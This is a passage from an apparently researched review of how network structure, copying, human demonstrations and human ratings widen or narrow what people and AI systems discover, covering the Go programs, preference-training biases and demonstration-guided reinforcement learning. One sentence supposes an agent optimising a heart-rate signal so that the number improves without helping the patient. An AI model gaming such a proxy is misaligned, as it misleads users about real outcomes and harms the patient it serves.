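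A second explanation is that Mason and Watts's players could jump to any point on the map, as Derex and Boyd point out in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). A group on a low peak could escape with a single lucky guess, so it lost little by converging early. People also don't always do better on fast networks. In a data science competition described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), groups on slow networks outperformed groups on fast ones in every trial.

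The review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) concludes that groups do best when either the network or the copying rule preserves variety and the other reduces it. If so, agents who read a leaderboard should probably have few links to one another on hard problems, because a leaderboard shows them the best method so far rather than the most common one.

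### When one discovery depends on another

In all these tasks, as in the copying tournament, the best solution is available from the start to anyone who tries it. Derex and Boyd designed an experiment in which some discoveries become possible only after earlier ones, as in research and technology.

Their participants developed a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three doses chosen from six ingredients, which allows 56 combinations. One combination unlocked a new ingredient called A1, and another unlocked B1. Remedies that used A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those that used B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. To get any further, someone had to combine A3 with B3.

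The participants worked in groups of six and had 72 trials each. In the fully connected groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after every trial. Each partially connected group was split into three pairs, whose members saw only each other's remedies until trial 36. After that, individuals occasionally moved between pairs. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports 144 participants, which makes 12 groups of each kind.

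| | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven of the 12 partially connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both. If the two kinds of group were equally likely to find both, a split this lopsided would occur in about one in 200 experiments.

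The fully connected groups had been ahead early on. When someone found a useful new ingredient, others adopted it within two trials in almost 70% of cases, so the whole group moved quickly along one path. Nobody then started on the other path, which would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. These groups reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average, about halfway through the experiment.

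In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all the pairs had happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine when they met. Three pairs choosing at random between two paths would all choose the same one a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. Separating the pairs therefore didn't guarantee that they would take different paths. A coordinator can ensure variety by assigning different directions, as Wen and colleagues did with their research agents.

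The other two groups did start along different paths, but after contact the pairs with lower scores dropped their own path for the better one, so the groups lost their variety before anyone had used it. Contact therefore helps only if each path has already gone far enough to contribute something.

Copying in this experiment was effortless and accurate, so the separated pairs were unlikely to lose what they knew. Derex and Boyd expect that outside the laboratory, small isolated groups would forget more and invent more slowly, and that some intermediate level of connection would be best. In the simulations in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021), the best density of links was also intermediate, and it depended on population size. Fully connected populations took about 65% longer to combine separate discoveries than randomly linked populations of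 the same size.

### How fast the best learner improves

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in 2004 that includes a formula for the value of variety. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most fall short by an amount that depends on how hard the skill is to copy, but the results vary, and occasionally a learner surpasses the person they copied. The next generation then copies that learner.

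Call the typical copying error a and the spread of results b. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, restate the model with a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. If the person copied has skill z, the chance that a learner ends up below some level x is

exp(−exp(−(x − z + a) / b)).

The average of this distribution is z − a + 0.577b. The chance that all N learners end up below x is the same expression raised to the power N, which turns out to be another Gumbel distribution, moved up by b × ln N. The best learner in each generation therefore differs from the person copied by an average of

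−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Copying error lowers skill, while spread raises it by an amount that grows with group size. With 100 learners, an error of 4 and a spread of 1, the best learner gains 1.18 per generation. Suppose some form of guidance reduces both error and spread. The table compares a strong version, which halves both, with a light version, which cuts error by 20% and spread by 5%.

| | Average learner compared with the person copied | Gain of the best learner per generation | Average skill in the tenth generation |
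|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −3.42 | +1.18 | +7.2 |
| Error and spread both halved | −1.71 | +0.59 | +3.6 |
| Error cut by 20%, spread by 5% | −2.65 | +1.72 | +12.9 |

(The last column measures skill from the level of the first person copied.)

In the first generation, strong guidance helps the average learner most, by 1.71 compared with 0.77 for light guidance, but it also halves the rate at which the group improves. The lightly guided group is already ahead in the second generation, and even the unguided group overtakes the strongly guided one in the fourth, so measuring only the first generation would make strong guidance look like the best choice.

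Strong guidance of this kind slows progress in a large group, but it also slows decline in a small one. Halving both the error and the spread halves the change in skill per generation, whether that change is a gain or a loss. With the same error and spread as before, a group of fewer than 31 learners loses skill over time, because so few attempts rarely include an exceptional one. A group of ten loses 1.12 per generation without guidance and 0.56 with strong guidance.

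March also argued that an organisation can raise its average performance and still become less likely to beat a large number of rivals, if its results vary less. If it raises its average by half a standard deviation and halves its spread, it will beat a single ordinary rival more often than not. Against a large number of rivals, winning takes an exceptional result, say two standard deviations above the ordinary average. An ordinary organisation achieves that 2.3% of the time, and the improved one only 0.13%.

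Both arguments are about spread in quality, not the output diversity that researchers measure in language models. If answers differ greatly in content but are all equally good, b is zero and the formula predicts no progress. Henrich's model also assumes that learners can recognise the best person and that skill has no ceiling. The first assumption is reasonable where a program can score every attempt, but much less reasonable where people disagree about what is good.

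### AI as a complement or a substitute

Zhong and colleagues used Henrich's model to study people who learn with the help of AI. In their model, AI reduces human variety, which is the reverse of people reducing the variety of what AI systems do. The arithmetic of error and spread would be the same in both cases, but estimating the size of each effect would require different evidence.

People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions and still do most of the work, while those who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the output. Zhong and colleagues assumed that using AI as a complement cuts copying error by 20% and spread by 5%, and that using it as a substitute cuts both by half. They simulated 1,000 people, with an initial error of 1 and a spread of 0.5. One population started with 10% of its members using AI as a complement, and another with 10% using it as a substitute.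 People tended to switch to the habits of those more skilled than themselves.

The substitute population had higher median skill at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. If everyone used AI from the start, Henrich's formula would put the complement population ahead by the second generation, so the gradual spread of AI use probably accounts for much of the delay.

With these numbers the formula gives a gain per generation of 2.74 without AI, 2.76 with the complement and 1.37 with the substitute. Even the light use of AI therefore adds almost nothing to long-run progress here, because in a population of 1,000 a small loss of spread nearly cancels a much larger cut in error. (One passage in the paper's supplement suggests that larger populations can better afford to lose spread, but the inequality it accompanies implies the opposite.)

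When Zhong and colleagues let all three habits compete in one mixed population, the substitute displaced the others. Everyone copies the same most skilled person, whatever that person's habit. The average learner falls short of that person by 0.71 without AI, 0.53 with the complement and 0.36 with the substitute, so substitute users look the most successful and others adopt their habit. A wider spread benefits the whole next generation, but the larger errors that come with it fall on the individual.

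Dividing the population into groups could reverse this. In one simulation with three groups, 85% of the encounters in which people could pick up a new habit were within their own group. The complement group had time to build its lead before the substitute reached it, and its habit then spread to the other groups. With other settings, the complement won only when more than about 90% of encounters were within groups. As in Derex and Boyd's experiment, partial separation protected an approach that looked worse in the short run.

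The result depends heavily on the assumed reductions. Zhong and colleagues chose the figures to illustrate the two habits, and they acknowledge that Henrich's original model has had little direct testing. If a real AI tool halved people's errors but reduced their spread by only a tenth, heavy use would be the better choice under the same formula.

### Language-model agents on networks

Two experiments from 2026 used language models instead of human participants. One weakly supports Mason and Watts, and the other fits neither side.

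He and colleagues repeated the map search with groups of 16 agents on the same eight networks, using new landscapes. Every agent was a separate copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the basic instructions, the arrangement of links made no detectable difference to the payoff over 480 games. The agents had almost no variety to lose, because 7,677 of their 7,680 first guesses were the exact centre of the map.

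The researchers then added one sentence that told each agent to choose its first point at random. The average payoff rose by 9.4 points out of 100, and groups with shorter paths now did better, as in the human experiment. The gap between the best and worst networks was less than three points and disappeared by the last round. Lazer and Friedman's account predicts that longer paths help on harder landscapes, but He and colleagues found no sign of this.

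Once they had information about their neighbours, the agents converged much faster than people. A choice counted as copying if it fell very close to a neighbour's previous one. By this measure, people copied 54% of the time, agents with the basic instructions 77%, and agents with random starts 86%. Over the game, the average distance between the choices of people in a group fell from 43 squares to 10, and in groups of agents it fell to two or three.

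The agents' copying was also less useful. People who copied more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with only 0.25 for agents with the basic instructions and 0.42 for those with random starts. A standard statistical search method copied about as often as the basic agents, but its copying was much more closely tied to payoff, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. It came within a point of the maximum in at least 91% of games, compared with 62% to 76% for the randomised agents. Frequent copying alone therefore does not explain the agents' poor results.

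This is a limited test of Lazer and Friedman. A game of 15 rounds left little time for a slow network to catch up, and any agent could jump anywhere on the map, so Derex and Boyd's objection to the human experiment applies here too. The agents were also copies of one model with the same instructions.

In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents propose formulas to fit scientific data, a task closer to research. In the main experiment, five copies of a small Qwen model worked on each of 100 problems for ten rounds. The agents worked independently in some teams, while in others each agent saw the answers of one neighbour (a ring), a central agent (a star) or everybody.

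The ring did worst, with an average error on new data about twice that of the independent team, though the difference on a typical problem was tiny. The star and the fully connected team did about as well as the independent one, but the results were too uncertain to show whether their links helped or hurt. The ring also produced the least variety, with a median of two distinct formulas per problem, compared with seven for the fully connected team and 8.5 for the independent one.

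The ring experiment can't separate the effect of the links from that of the timing, so it isn't a clear counterexample to Lazer and Friedman's account, in which a sparse network should preserve variety. The ring's five agents answered in turn, each reading the latest answer from the one before, so an idea could pass through all of them in a single round. The fully connected agents saw only answers from the previous round. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2025 study of language models that is closer to Lazer and Friedman's account, which found that moderately sparse networks did best.

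Shi and colleagues found a larger difference when the agents had no contact. Dividing 50 calls to the model among ten independent runs, instead of using them in one long run, cut the average error by a factor of about five. The median improvement was only about 1.3-fold, so a minority of problems accounted for most of the gain. Even with independent runs, the formulas beat a constant guess on only 38 of the 100 problems. The model was weak, and a stronger one might lose less in a long run.

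How the final answer was chosen also changed the comparison between teams. When a program searched everything a team had ever proposed for the formula that best fitted the training data, the fully connected team roughly matched the independent one. When the program could choose only from the last round, the fully connected team's average error was more than five times as large. Its agents had apparently often found a better formula earlier and then moved away from it together, and the full record kept that formula available.

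## The case that human guidance narrows what AI finds

In the models of copying, the main risk is outdated information, because a learner that copies too much keeps doing what used to work. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the field's pioneers, worry instead that a system that learns only from people may never find anything better than what people already have. People can't demonstrate what they don't know, and they may not recognise it when they see it.

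### Demonstrations and judgments as ceilings

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating humans can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't take a system far beyond them. Human data, by definition, doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. Silver and Sutton also think developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model.

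Silver and Sutton also argue that relying on human ratings puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. In preference training, a person decides whether an answer is good without seeing what happens when somebody acts on it. If raters undervalue a strategy, the system loses reward whenever it tries that strategy, so it stops using it.

They would replace such ratings with grounded rewards, which measure consequences. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials agent from measurements of tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too, since the objection is to anyone, human or not, judging an action before seeing its results. For example, someone who eats a cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence, while an expert who scores the recipe is predicting one.

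Silver and Sutton support this claim with examples from history. An agent trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. Getting past each way of thinking took experiments. That seems right, but the physicists who overturned Newton's theory had learned it first. The history shows that inherited knowledge needs testing, which is a weaker claim than saying it holds learners back.

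### What happened in Go

The best evidence that human guidance narrows what AI finds comes from the board game Go. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved it by having it play against itself. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, without human games. It started with only the rules and random moves.

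*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. Given a board position, a neural network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search program uses the network to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations per move, and usually picks a better move than the network alone would. The program plays against itself using these moves, and training adjusts the network so that its probabilities more closely match the search's choices and its estimates more closely match the actual winner. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger. The program played 4.9 million games this way in three days.

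The search rule suggests how a human start could narrow exploration. When two moves look equally good, the search prefers the one with the higher value of

network probability / (1 + number of times already tried).

Suppose a network trained on human games gives a conventional move a probability of 0.3 and a strange one 0.001. If the two look equally good, the search will try the conventional move about 300 times before it tries the strange one. A network that starts from random play will also come to favor some moves, but not necessarily the ones humans favor. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later favored variations that were previously unknown. Human beginners learn "ladders", a capturing pattern, early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

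Silver and colleagues compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

| Program | Trained on human games | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4,858 |
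| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

The table omits the most famous result, AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee after three days of training. The match is a poor test of the effect of human data because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, one design change added over 600 Elo points and another added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point advantage is expected to win about 999 of 1,000 games, so the new design could have produced the 100–0 score by itself.

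They also ran a fairer comparison by training a network of the new design only to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in strength within 24 hours. So imitation alone had a limit in Go. However, language models usually learn by imitation and then by some form of reinforcement learning, and this comparison doesn't cover that combination.

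AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and handcrafted features of the board, and it lost to Zero 89–11. The human contribution apparently made the program weaker, though part of the gap may come from the features rather than the games. But Master had already won all 60 of its games against the best human players, so any limit the human games imposed was well above human level.

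This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that systems built on human data can't go beyond human knowledge. They can if they then learn by trial and error and something other than human opinion determines what succeeded, as the rules do in Go. The Go programs are therefore evidence about learning from human demonstrations, but not about whether human ratings limit what a system can learn.

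AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, also began with human work. Silver and Sutton present it as an early success of learning from experience, since it generated about a hundred million proofs by working with a formal proof checker. But it started from around a hundred thousand proofs based on human work, about one for every thousand it generated.

### Children and the toy

Demonstrations can also narrow what human learners find. Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave children an unfamiliar toy with several hidden functions. According to *Accessing the Inaccessible*, some children first watched an adult who knew the toy demonstrate part of what it did. Others watched an adult who didn't know the toy set off a hidden function, apparently by accident. The children then played freely.

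Children whose teacher had demonstrated one function of a toy played almost exclusively with that function, according to *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*. Children who had no such lesson were more likely to explore the toy and discover its other functions.

The taught children may have been reasoning quite well. If an adult who knows a toy shows you one thing it does, there is probably little else worth showing, but seeing someone discover the same thing by accident gives you no reason to think so. On this reading, the children explored less because the lesson wrongly implied that it was complete.

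A later study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, limits the conclusion. It used a toy with four functions and separated instruction from demonstration.

Instruction led children to explore the target function more deeply. It reduced their exploration of the other functions only when it followed a demonstration. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, children also copy pointless steps more faithfully when an adult presents those steps as "how we do it" rather than as one person's habit.

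The parallel with AI training is loose. Supervised fine-tuning makes a demonstrated answer more probable whatever its author meant to imply, and this requires no inference about the author. A language model that reads an example in its prompt may be closer to the child, since it can respond to what the example suggests about what the user wants.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

No program can score a poem the way the rules of Go score a game, so developers use human raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that these raters have a typicality bias, meaning they favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process.

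To model the bias, Zhang and colleagues use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical the answer is. The reward that a model learns from raters is then

reward = true quality + w × log(base probability),

where w is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best model under a KL penalty gives

new probability ∝ base probability^(1 + w/beta) × exp(true quality / beta).

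Without the bias, equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any positive w raises the exponent above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If w is 0.2 and beta is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The chance that five requests all produce the same joke rises from 3% to 29%, even though raters found the jokes equally funny.

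To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. When the difference in typicality rose from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, an answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 percentage points with one base model and 19 with another. The estimates of w were 0.57 and 0.65.

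However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more useful, so some of the measured "bias" may be good judgment.

The estimates of w also can't be used directly in the formula. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates w from the average log probability per word-piece, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is that average multiplied by the answer's length. With a beta of 0.1, the estimates seem to imply a drastic exponent of about 7, but for answers of 100 word-pieces, correcting for length reduces it to about 1.06. The effect could still be large for very short answers, such as the name of a US state, if raters are equally biased about those. The evidence that the bias exists is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can cause a collapse.

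A further test compared five base models with four preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The base models gave the higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. The test did not control for correctness, but it allows a rough comparison of human and AI judges. The base models agreed with the judges on 52% to 56% of pairs in a dataset of summaries judged by people, and on 58% to 60% in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was the judge. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 is more biased than people, but it gives no reason to expect that replacing human raters with an AI model would remove the bias.

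Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove this preference either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would capture this one too. The same paper reports that answers don't always lose variety and, depending on the model and the dataset, can even be more varied than the texts they are supposed to match.

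### How a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Typicality bias is a preference that raters share. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) studies what happens when raters disagree.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. A reward model that fits these ratings scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training with a KL penalty of weight beta then multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.41/beta), or 1.5 to the power 1/beta. With a beta of 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives answer A about 98% of the time.

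When beta is 0.1, an 80% majority among raters becomes 99.9999% in the model. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 even a 51% majority becomes 98%. The model would reproduce the raters' actual split only if beta were 1.

This can stop a model from solving problems. Slocum and colleagues imagine giving a geometry problem that needs coordinates to a model whose raters preferred classical constructions 60% of the time. If the model used coordinates in 40% of its attempts, it would almost certainly try them at least once in 16 attempts. If it used them in only 1.7% of attempts, the chance would be about one in four.

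The raters only slightly prefer A, and the choice of beta determines how much training amplifies that preference, so human judgment is only part of the cause here. An AI judge that preferred A 60% of the time would produce the same 98%.

Amplifying the majority is useful when one answer is better and some raters missed it. In that case, a model should always give the majority's choice. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in one of the datasets that Slocum and colleagues used, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. But amplifying the majority does harm when the minority has different values or when both answers are good.

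Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, with a weight alpha. The other charges it for giving answers that the reference model finds unlikely, with the usual weight beta. The best model then satisfies

new probability ∝ reference probability^(beta/alpha) × exp(reward / alpha).

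Setting alpha equal to beta gives the ordinary method, which turns a 60% preference into 98% when both are 0.1. With beta still at 0.1, raising alpha to 0.2 gives 88%, and raising it to 1 leaves the preference at 60%.

Full proportionality, however, brings back clumsy answers along with unusual good ones. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1, the exponent on the reference probability is 0.1. If raters value two answers equally, and one is a thousand times less likely than the other under the reference model, it ends up only about half as likely as the other after training. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with alpha between beta and 1.

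Soft Preference Learning was tested against ordinary DPO on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The usual way to get more variety from a DPO model is to raise its temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each next word-piece. At high temperatures, this produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers instead. In all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, it gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature. In six of the nine, it beat every alternative way of sampling from the DPO model that was tested.

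On mathematics problems, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions, but the new method did better on hard ones when the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, it beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result at 128. This pattern would be expected if DPO had suppressed methods that were rarely useful but occasionally necessary. However, the preference data came from UltraFeedback, so the majority preferences that DPO amplified were GPT-4's. The result is therefore better evidence for the mathematics of amplification than for a special role for human raters.

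### Most tasks are not like Go

The main reply to Silver and Sutton is that Go is unusually easy to learn by trial and error. The rules determine what the board will look like after any move, so a program can simulate the game perfectly, and every game ends with a clear winner. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a day-long laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years.

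Another advantage of self-play is that the program always faces an opponent of its own strength, so even a beginner making random moves wins about half its games and can learn from those wins. In theorem proving, by contrast, a beginner trying random steps might never complete an interesting proof.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They write that earlier reinforcement learning succeeded in simulators with clear rewards but did not extend to open-ended problems, which is why the field turned to human data. They also acknowledge that real trials, such as those for a new drug, take time however good the AI is.

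Silver and Sutton answer that agents can now act in the real world, mainly through computers, and that the world provides many measurable signals, from exam results to energy consumption. An agent could also learn a model of its environment and use it to plan. But somebody has to choose which signals to reward. Heart rate is only a rough measure of health, and an agent that optimises it may improve the number without helping the patient. Silver and Sutton propose that users' feedback should adjust the choice of signals over time, so that a small amount of human guidance directs a large amount of independent learning. This is a reasonable plan, but it makes human judgment part of the reward again. If users are slow to see the value of an unfamiliar strategy, their judgment could again partly limit what agents find.

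Human ratings still have the two biases described above, but the reply shows that these are hard to avoid without a simulator, proof checker or test suite. Where one exists, as in mathematics and much of programming, the case for learning from experience is strong, although the Go and AlphaProof results don't settle how much human data to start with.

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an account by its investor Sequoia Capital. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Sutton has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according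 to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

The investment shows that some wealthy investors find the argument convincing, not that it is correct. Ineffable's approach is more extreme than the 2025 essay's proposal to combine the discoveries of self-taught systems with the breadth that language models get from human text, so the essay's claim could still be true even if the company fails. But if Ineffable succeeds on problems without a ready-made simulator or score, the main reply to Silver and Sutton will be much weaker.

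## The case that human guidance widens what AI finds

AlphaGo Zero won some games against itself even with random moves, but in many other tasks an untrained agent never succeeds, so it learns nothing from trial and error. The case for guidance rests mainly on these tasks. A person can widen what an agent explores by showing it how to reach parts of a problem that it would never reach alone.

### When random attempts never succeed

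Suppose a task needs 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion) attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, its first success would take about 35 years on average. If a demonstration covers the first 15 choices, only five remain, and the agent succeeds once in 4^5 (1,024) attempts, which takes about a second.

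The guided agent tries fewer different sequences. In a million attempts, it tries the same 1,024 endings about a thousand times each, while an unguided agent tries almost a million different sequences. But the unguided agent has only about a one in a million chance of finding the reward. Even if a thousand better sequences began differently from the demonstration, it would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding any of them, so the demonstration rules out alternatives that an unguided agent would almost certainly have missed anyway.

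This depends on the reward coming only at the end. If every correct choice earned its own reward, the agent would need about four tries per choice, or 80 in total, and could learn without a demonstration.

Language models have the same difficulty with hard problems. If worked examples raised a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 10%, the share of eight-attempt groups with no correct solution to learn from would fall from Zhou's figure of 92% to 43%.

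### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was a well-known test of exploration in the 2010s. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder and a rope, take a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

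Their method uses one recording of a successful game. The agent first starts near the end of the recording, where it needs only a few more correct actions. When at least 20% of its attempts from that point match the demonstrator's score, the starting point moves back a little, so the agent has only a short new stretch to learn at each stage. This continues until the agent plays the whole game from the beginning. In the 20-choice task, moving back one choice at a time would take about 80 attempts in total.

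Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novice players, recorded a game worth 71,500 points with a tool that let them rewind their mistakes. The agent was rewarded only for its game score, not for imitating the recording, and it scored 74,500. It picked up more diamonds than they had, and it continued by a different route using a key that they hadn't known reappears after a while.

Salimans and Chen list earlier scores of about 3,700 and 6,600 for methods without demonstrations, and about 4,700, 29,400 and 41,100 for methods with them. The methods that used demonstrations generally scored much higher, though the weakest of them scored lower than the best method without them. The methods also differed in other ways.

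A toy problem allows a cleaner comparison. An agent must choose correctly between two actions many times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. With the same learning algorithm, training time grew exponentially with the number of choices in the sequence when the agent always started from the beginning, but only with the square of that number when it started from points in a demonstration.

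The result in the full game was fragile. When Salimans and Chen made the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score dropped to 10,000. They couldn't get the method to work on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, too long to check how much the results varied between runs. The agent beat its demonstrators, but expert human players report scores more than ten times as high as the demonstration's.

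### Guidance that fades out

An agent that always had to follow its teacher would struggle to surpass it. Several methods therefore reduce the guidance as the agent improves.

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a new agent, the student, with help from an older agent, the teacher, on 30 tasks in simulated 3D environments. The student chooses all its own actions, but training minimises

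reinforcement-learning loss + λ × disagreement with the teacher.

A high λ makes the student imitate the teacher, and at zero the student learns from reward alone. Schmitt and colleagues trained a population of students in parallel and had the weaker ones copy the settings of the stronger ones, which adjusted λ automatically during training. λ fell almost to zero after about two billion steps. The student kept improving after that and scored 56.9, compared with the teacher's 39.7, on a scale where 100 is human performance.

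The student had a larger network than its teacher, which probably accounts for part of that lead. A better comparison is with the same large network trained without a teacher. The student needed about a seventh as many steps as this unguided agent to reach a score of 30 and about two-thirds as many to reach 50, so its advantage shrank as both improved. With a separate expert teacher for each task, the student's final score was 42% higher than the unguided agent's. The step counts leave out the teachers' own training. The teachers were also AI agents, so the experiment shows what fading guidance can do but not whether people would make good teachers.

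The KL penalty in language-model training similarly pulls the model towards an earlier one, but with a constant beta the pull doesn't weaken as the model improves.

In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a guide acts for the first part of each attempt and the learner acts for the rest. The guide can be a program trained on demonstrations or one written by hand. When the two together do well enough, the learner takes over earlier, until it acts alone. Salimans and Chen had to restart the game from saved moments, which is impossible outside a simulator. Here the guide gets the learner to a promising situation by acting, so the method could also work on a physical robot.

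Uchendu and colleagues prove that the guide can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. On tasks built like a combination lock, that number grows exponentially with the length of the task under simple random exploration. With a guide, it grows only polynomially, provided that the guide visits the situations that the best strategy would visit, even if it doesn't choose the right actions in them.

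They tested the method on a simulated robot arm. The learner without the guide also had the demonstrations in its memory, so the last two columns of the table differ only in whether a guide acted first.

| Task | Demonstrations | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning, no guide | Reinforcement learning with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift any object | 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| Lift any object | 200 | 23% | 92% | 92% |
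| Lift a chosen object | 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| Lift a chosen object | 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

The guide learned by imitation, so the "imitation alone" column shows roughly how good it was. On the harder task, the learner succeeded 54% of the time with a guide that succeeded only about 5% of the time. A guide that succeeded nearly ten times as often raised the learner's success rate by only one percentage point. This suggests that the guide helped through where it took the learner, not through how well it completed the task. On the easier task, the learner didn't need a guide once it had 200 demonstrations.

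A guide can also make learning worse. In a simulated door task with plenty of recorded data, the learner scored 28.5 with the guide and 50.2 without it. Uchendu and colleagues warn that learners can inherit a guide's biases, and that a guide trained to stand still in a small maze could make learning slower than it would be with random exploration.

Agents can also reach rare rewards without human demonstrations. Uchendu and colleagues point out that methods that seek out uncertain options can avoid exponential growth without a guide, although they need uncertainty estimates that are hard to get from neural networks. They also cite a 2021 method by Ecoffet and colleagues that takes its starting points from the agent's own exploration. Language-model developers have mostly kept the older order of imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

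### Agents that outgrow their experts

In the methods above, a designer decides when the guidance ends, but some agents have learned for themselves when to copy. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes agents from Google DeepMind that can watch a person do something in an unfamiliar simulated world and copy it immediately. The agents learned to do this through reinforcement learning, without recordings of people. During training, they shared their world with an expert bot that had the answer.

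An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains the training. In each world, the agent has to visit several coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses a point for each wrong one. With five spheres, only two of the 24 possible circuits are correct. The bot demonstrates one of them and then disappears for part of the time, so an agent that only follows the bot will do badly once it has gone.

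In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent went through four stages. It wandered without improving much, then learned to follow the bot, and then learned to remember the route after the bot had gone. Finally, it began to work out the order by testing possibilities and no longer needed the bot. By then it was completing the circuit more efficiently than the bot. Agents that hadn't first learned to follow did not experiment this way. Agents trained without a bot did not even partly solve the task when tested on five spheres.

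This is good evidence that copying can lead to independent exploration, but it did not always do so. When training gradually enlarged the world, the agent kept relying on the bot and never reached the fourth stage. It seems to have become independent only when the task stayed the same for long enough.

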